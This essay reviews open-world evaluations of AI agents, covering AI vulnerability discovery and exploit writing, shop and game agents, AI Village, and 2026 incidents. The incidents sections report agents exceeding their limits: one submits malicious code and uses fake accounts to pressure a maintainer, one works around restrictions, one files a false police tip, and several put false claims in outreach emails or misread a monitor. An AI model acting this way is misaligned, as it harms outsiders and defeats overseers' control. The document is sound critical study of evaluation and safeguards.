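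Anthropic's model reported its first Firefox flaw after twenty minutes. Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in total, including those unrelated to security.

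The benchmark gave the first signal, but the model might have been recalling flaws rather than discovering them. The Firefox work showed that it could discover them, because nobody had reported these flaws before.

To attack somebody, a hacker also needs an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to do something such as read private files. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for the flaws it had found. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, the model succeeded in two cases, and only in a test version of the browser with important protections removed. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

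It lasted about a month. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on 7 April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that the new model had produced working exploits 181 times when they reran the experiment. They found the same jump on an internal benchmark of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, where Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 had never taken full control of any program.

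This is the best example so far of why rare successes matter. Anthropic was right to pay attention to Opus 4.6's two exploits. But the exploit test was very different from a one-off showcase like the C compiler. The researchers ran it hundreds of times in a closed environment, with a clear criterion for success, so they could repeat it on the next model. The test was close to a benchmark, and Carlini and colleagues call the rerun a benchmark.

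Anthropic's forecast was also easier to make than an outsider's, because the company was building the next model itself. Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of testing, so Mythos Preview may already have existed in some form when Anthropic published the forecast on 6 March. The company also had a commercial interest, having just released a security product based on Claude. Both facts make the forecast weaker evidence that outside evaluators could do the same, though neither makes it wrong.

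#### Who acted

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, these included large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 groups that build or maintain critical software. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction.

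The test clearly changed a decision, and the head start was probably useful, but it was short. In June, Anthropic reported that its public models could also build exploits when it turned off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

#### What followed

Carlini and colleagues expected the flaws they reported to be a lower bound on what people would find over the next few months, and they warned of a tumultuous transition. The first prediction came true. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what his firm is seeing to AI.

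VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5%. This small share supports the claim that the ability has spread, because many other researchers and companies must have found the rest. Counting from the Firefox announcement to the 100,000th entry gives a lead time of about eight months. The true lead time is shorter, because the increase in entries built up during the year and 100,000 is just a round number.

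The evidence on attacks is more mixed. VulnCheck finds that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. By CVE.ICU's counts, 1.4% is about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,370 in 2026, with six weeks of the year still to go. The number of flaws that defenders must fix urgently would then have doubled. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is less reassuring than VulnCheck and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both exploitation and discovery.

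The number of published exploits doesn't settle whether the early warnings have come true. VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with some 20,000 in all of 2025. But Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a well-known flaw becomes public. His team most often rejected code repositories because they contained no exploit.

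The early warnings that models would find flaws and learn to exploit them have come true. People still disagree about whether attackers have gained as much as defenders.

### A shop and a video game

Anthropic and Andon Labs began publishing results from Project Vend in June 2025. In the first phase, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. Anthropic nevertheless suggested that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because many of the failures looked fixable.

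The second phase, which used newer models and several locations, supported that view. Anthropic reported a profit each week. But *Wall Street Journal* staff who tried to manipulate Claudius got it to give away all its products for free.

These results are consistent, because an agent can make money from customers who mostly behave well and still be helpless against people who want to rob it. The profit is evidence of what the agent can do under favourable conditions, which a shop open to the public can't count on.

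In spring 2026, Andon Labs went ahead with a public shop anyway. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna's job includes hiring human employees, designing the brand and choosing the products. Unlike most open-world evaluations, this test has a natural date for judging the result, the end of the lease, but that is not until around 2029. Early sales would be weak evidence, since curious visitors may come just to see a shop run by an AI.

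The models, the locations and the job all changed across Project Vend's three phases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Project Vend may be a warning with a long lead time or one that has not come true yet, and without a deadline it is hard to tell which.

The *Pokémon* case is different because it mostly demonstrated a failure. On Anthropic's livestream in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in one part of *Pokémon Red* for nearly 80 hours. Kapoor and colleagues say the run clearly illustrates the limits of early-2025 agents.

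Those limits didn't hold for long. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, an almost identical game. The first run took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had built a scaffold that read information directly from the game's memory and included helpers for finding a path and solving boulder puzzles. He kept changing it while the model played. A second run, with the finished scaffold, took about half as long.

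Finding a way through a cave is a large part of the game, so Zhang's path-finding helper did some of what the test was supposed to measure. The helpers were copies of Gemini with special instructions, so this undermines the test less than it might seem to, but the two runs still don't show that Gemini was the better player. They do show that an 80-hour stall was poor evidence of what agents in general would be unable to do two months later.

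### The same question in a controlled test

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, mostly in closed environments. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* quotes the institute's account of how the tests became harder. The institute first questioned models in a chat, then used hacking exercises, and now runs simulated attacks that take many steps.

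In these simulations, an agent has to break into a company network built for the purpose. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

On the narrow question of whether models are getting better at attacks, these tests supported much the same warning as Anthropic's work, at almost the same time and in a more useful form. The institute doesn't sell the models, and it can compare a new model with earlier ones on the same tests, which a single demonstration doesn't allow. Three years of earlier results also help readers judge whether a new result is surprising.

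The tests have their own weaknesses. The network that Mythos Preview beat was small and poorly defended, so its success is weak evidence that it could break into a well-protected company. The institute has also kept making its tests harder, so results from different years show that models have improved but not how fast.

Anthropic's Firefox work also showed what happens to the people who have to deal with the results, which a simulated network can't show. Mozilla's engineers had to sort through the reports, and they asked for all of them in bulk because checking each one first was too slow. A month later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found with Mythos Preview. Anyone who read this in April could have guessed that repairs rather than discovery would be the bottleneck, which was probably the most useful part of the warning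 for companies that write software.

### False alarms, misses and lucky hits

None of these cases is a clear false alarm, partly because the evaluators made few predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Kapoor and colleagues could have forecast, for example, that Apple would remove at least 10,000 agent-submitted apps by the end of 2026. The forecast might well have been wrong, but people could have learned from the error.

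Open-world evaluations failed to give early warning of at least one change. The number of new apps grew by 30% in 2025 as people without programming skills began to build them with AI. None of the ten tests in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, which covers February 2025 to March 2026, involved publishing an app. By the time they ran their own test of app publishing, the change was already visible in Apple's app review queue. To warn people early, evaluators have to guess which ability will matter next, and a good test method doesn't help them make that guess.

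Anyone who had based their plans on the failure of the *Pokémon* run could have been falsely reassured, which may be more dangerous than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some of a regulator's effort, but a regulator who relaxes after a failed test may have only a few months before a better model or scaffold succeeds.

The warnings drew the clearest responses from organisations that could act on them directly. Mozilla received reports of specific flaws, with test cases that triggered them and suggested fixes. Anthropic controlled the model it was worried about. Apple received a more general warning about what spammers might do, and it is much harder to tell what the company changed as a result.

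These conclusions rest on very few cases, which are far from a random sample. The cases are famous, and striking results are more likely to become famous. All four demonstrations used a Claude model, and Anthropic ran or helped to run three of them. Even if four out of four independent warnings had come true, the 95% lower bound on the share of such warnings that come true would be only 47% (the fourth root of 0.05).

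The warnings that came true are also less impressive because AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026. Somebody who predicted "agents will soon be much better at this" about every task would have been right most of the time, without running any tests. To show that open-world evaluations add something, evaluators would have to beat that forecast. They could publish a probability and a date with each demonstration, including the ones that fail, and name some abilities that they expect *not* to spread. After twenty or thirty demonstrations, they could tell whether watching an agent closely for ten days makes people better at predicting what comes next.

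## Whether the test must run in the live world

Twenty or thirty more demonstrations could put as many more agents in contact with real customers, reviewers and websites. In July 2026, one agent under test submitted malicious code to a real software project, and another sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Both testing organisations have since restricted their agents' internet access. Evaluators who do the same will lose something, but less than the name "open-world evaluation" suggests.

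### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation includes only what its builders thought to put in. Apple's reviewers approved an app with a sound toggle that does nothing, but a simulation built from Apple's published rules would probably have rejected it. Real people can also be more inventive than a script. *Wall Street Journal* staff manipulated Anthropic's shop agent into giving away its stock, whereas ThinkingBox's simulated customers always cooperate.

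Building a faithful copy can also cost more than using the original, especially if an agent may pick its own email provider or web host. The builders would then need to copy every service it might pick, so they have to restrict its choices or let it use the real services.

A live test combines real people's judgement, real platforms, real money and the open internet, but evaluators can also use these separately. In the maintainer study of SWE-bench Verified, for example, real maintainers reviewed AI-written code, but no agent contacted their projects.

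### A test that changes between runs

Kapoor and colleagues concede that when a test uses the live internet, evaluators can't easily tell whether an agent succeeded because it can do a whole class of tasks or because it found a solution to this particular one online. The information available to agents also grows, so results from the same test a year later are no longer comparable. Benchmarks that require internet access, such as GAIA, have the same problems.

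Publishing logs makes this slightly worse. The App Store logs, for example, give future agents a record of a successful submission.

A closed environment can start every run from the same state. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island without internet access. Twelve recorded that they could combine a jump with a movement, a technique for reaching raised platforms. The thirteenth never recorded it and never reached a platform. An evaluator who ran only one agent might have gotten that one and concluded that the model couldn't discover the technique. The researchers also ran five agents on each of two other models, and five more Claude agents with some of their instructions removed. These comparisons would be very difficult to make fairly on a changing website.

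Closed tests can also become harder to repeat over time. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulated environment for watching many agents over several weeks. Its developers released the prompts, configuration and logs, but note that others can repeat a run exactly only while AI companies still offer the same model versions.

### AI Village

AI Village has put agents to work on the live internet since April 2025, long enough to show what such a test can find and what it costs other people. The non-profit Sage runs it. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and the agents pursue a shared goal for one to three weeks at a time. Goals have included raising money for charity, reducing global poverty and opening merchandise stores. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, explains that benchmarks don't show what an agent does with a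 computer and an open-ended goal. (Shoshannah Tekofsky also co-wrote the proposal for open-world evaluations.)

The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. If they all work the whole time, that is an increase from 8 to 216 agent-hours a day. The models, goals and rules have changed too, so it is hard to measure progress from the project's history. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

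In the first season, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. *My pitch for the AI Village* mentions this sum and suggests, as a wild guess, that people working on AI safety should fund the project at $4 million a year, so its author clearly values the project for something other than fundraising.

Observers have mostly learned how agents fail over time. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to save to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. Kozobarich found that this process preserves conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. Once, the agents made up a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it didn't exist, they rejected the correction and pointed to their logs, which proved only that they had searched.

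The agents also had trouble judging when a task was finished. They took five minutes to expand an idea for a scavenger hunt into a global project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and once stopped 80 minutes early. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. CRUX's research agents also stopped early, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to the Village.

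A closed environment with the same memory system, group chat and long working days could probably have produced all of these failures without the live internet.

#### Three hundred emails

The agents' emails are both a better argument for live testing and the clearest argument against it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of them containing false statements. To promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, the agents wrote to the charity Heifer International, which turned them down. One agent told the others that the rejection counted as "social proof", and the agents later claimed in emails that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it around the world.

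It is unclear how much a real charity added to this finding. Tekofsky describes two replies from different representatives, while Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated. Either way, an evaluator could have sent a short refusal from a simulated charity. The agents' exaggerations came afterwards, in their own chat, memory files and emails.

Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. This mistake was the public's main protection, so more capable agents would have bothered more people.

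At Christmas 2025, an AI Village agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, which infuriated him. Simon Willison, a software developer who traced the email to the project, objected that such experiments waste the time of people who aren't involved. The problem isn't limited to AI Village. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a message whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. None of the three rules the message listed for the agent forbade emailing strangers.

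AI Village has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails. This was the right decision, but it changed the test. During a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more effort into proving that the campaign was genuine than into finding donors, partly because they weren't allowed to contact people who hadn't contacted them first. Kozobarich thinks they also neglected the options they still had. Because of the restriction, the campaign's results don't show how well an unrestricted agent could raise money.

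### The incidents of 2026

The most serious case came from a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

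In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But these faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

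The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The agents under test had changed the live world within days. The formulas for repeated attempts assume independence, so they don't apply to runs like these.

Several other incidents involved tests that were supposed to be closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. A sandbox with an unnoticed connection can be riskier than a live test because nobody expects the agent to reach anyone outside it.

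In an October post, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the actions was the false murder tip, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

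Detection took anywhere from days to months:

| Incident | When it happened | When people found or reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI's hacking test | 25–28 July | A security alert on 28 July; the institute stopped all runs within an hour |
| The false tip | 18 July | Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later |
| The earliest of the four misconfigured tests | January | Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later |

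The date in the second row comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The January case took so long partly because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Its next search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four. Log searches can cover hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they can find an agent's actions only after it has taken them.

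The App Store run used the live world because Apple's real review process was part of what the run was meant to test. In UK AISI's test, by contrast, the internet was mainly a source of tools, and a local copy of the necessary software might have been enough. The Claude model that sent the tip was working on random pages, so saved copies with forms that don't send anything would probably have worked just as well. Evaluators could give up this kind of internet access and still learn nearly as much.

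### What a closed test can still show

UK AISI's own investigation of the incident is good evidence for closed tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack without internet access, using a simulator to produce the responses to the agent's commands. They started from a summary of the agent's work up to just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the agent continue.

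After as many as 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, although when they asked it separately, it usually recognised that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. The live incident had shown that the model could behave this way. The replays showed that a lack of information about the maintainer wasn't the whole explanation, and no evaluator could responsibly have tested that on real maintainers.

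The replays also show the limits of simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. Much of the simulator's realism also came from the live run, since it relied on details from the original incident.

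The live run didn't avoid this problem either, since Mythos 5 often described the real maintainer as simulated. The researchers therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model says that nothing is real. Whether the agent believes its surroundings are real matters less in a test of ability.

Kapoor and colleagues count some sandboxed tests as open-world evaluations, and these tests show that the other features of such evaluations don't require a live setting. The C compiler project and the *Pokémon* run were both long, and outsiders could still examine the compiler closely. Papailiopoulos's work with Claude Code showed that human help doesn't require a live setting either.

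The table applies this to some of the main findings from earlier tests.

| Finding | Could a closed test have produced it? |
| --- | --- |
| Agents can write a C compiler that handles real programs. | Yes, and one did. |
| An agent invents a phone number instead of asking for one. | Probably, with a copy of Apple's form |
| Agents turn a charity's rejection into an endorsement. | Probably, with a scripted reply |
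| Apple approves an app with a broken feature. | No, unless Apple's reviewers took part |
| A maintainer recognises and refuses malicious code. | Only with maintainers who had agreed to take part |

The last two findings are about how people and institutions respond to agents, and a sandbox can't reveal much about that unless those people take part in the test. This makes a sandbox less useful for early warning, because a regulator needs to know both what agents can do and whether existing defences work. But a sandbox could still produce many of the findings about the agents themselves.

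Evaluators could therefore run most of the test in a closed environment and use the live world only for the step that depends on outsiders. The App Store team did something similar when it stopped its dry runs before submission. A closed environment is also better for the repeated runs needed to estimate a success rate. If an agent acts against outsiders in 1% of runs, a single live run has only a 1% chance of revealing this, while 122 independent runs have a 71% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹²²).

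### Safeguards for tests that stay live

The App Store run had some protection, such as the virtual machine and Apple's required approval, but Kapoor and colleagues accepted known security risks in OpenClaw to find out what the agent could do. They missed the invented phone number during the run, so they now recommend a second agent that watches the first and flags problems as they happen.

Monitoring has to be fast to be useful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new tools alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Half an hour is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but an agent can send hundreds of emails in that time. Blocking is safer for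 actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or publishing code, but it will sometimes stop legitimate work, so evaluators would have to record each block as an intervention.

An agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor should therefore be told which people and systems are real, and should assess what the agent does to them independently of the reasons the agent gives.

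Limits on an agent's permissions work even if nobody notices a problem. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, recommends giving agents few permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It was written for hacking tests, but most of the advice applies to any agent with an email account. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. By that standard, restricting an agent's email account to approved addresses is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to send unsolicited emails.

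UK AISI has made similar changes. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reports that it has tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its evaluations around the start of October. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in the institute's hacking tests.

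Consent is feasible when evaluators know in advance whom the agent will deal with. A charity could agree to receive an agent's emails, or maintainers could review its code in a private copy of their project. People might pay closer attention than usual if they knew a test was under way, so evaluators could ask them to agree to a test at an unspecified time within the next few months. Evaluators can't get consent in advance if the agent can write to anybody it finds online.

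Disclosure after a run is easier than getting consent, but it can't replace it. Kapoor and colleagues' notice to Apple gave the company time to prepare but no say in whether the test took place. When people haven't agreed to take part, an evaluator should at least do what UK AISI did after its incident. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the affected users and remove what the agents had left behind.

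Evaluators may also need legal protection, because safety tests can break an AI company's terms of service. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers for safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators who run such tests in good faith. They credit the idea to Longpre and colleagues (2024). Kapoor and colleagues were still asking in May 2026, which suggests that developers haven't offered this protection widely. Some cooperation now happens through individual agreements. For instance, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed on terms for studying the July transcripts together, and UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

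A safe harbour from an AI company would also cover only part of the risk in a live test. Anthropic or OpenAI can promise not to penalise an evaluator for how they use its model, but neither can waive the rights of a website where the agent acts. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in July had violated its terms. An evaluator who wants to test agents on a platform like GitHub would need the platform's permission too, and the platform could then set limits on what the agent may do there.
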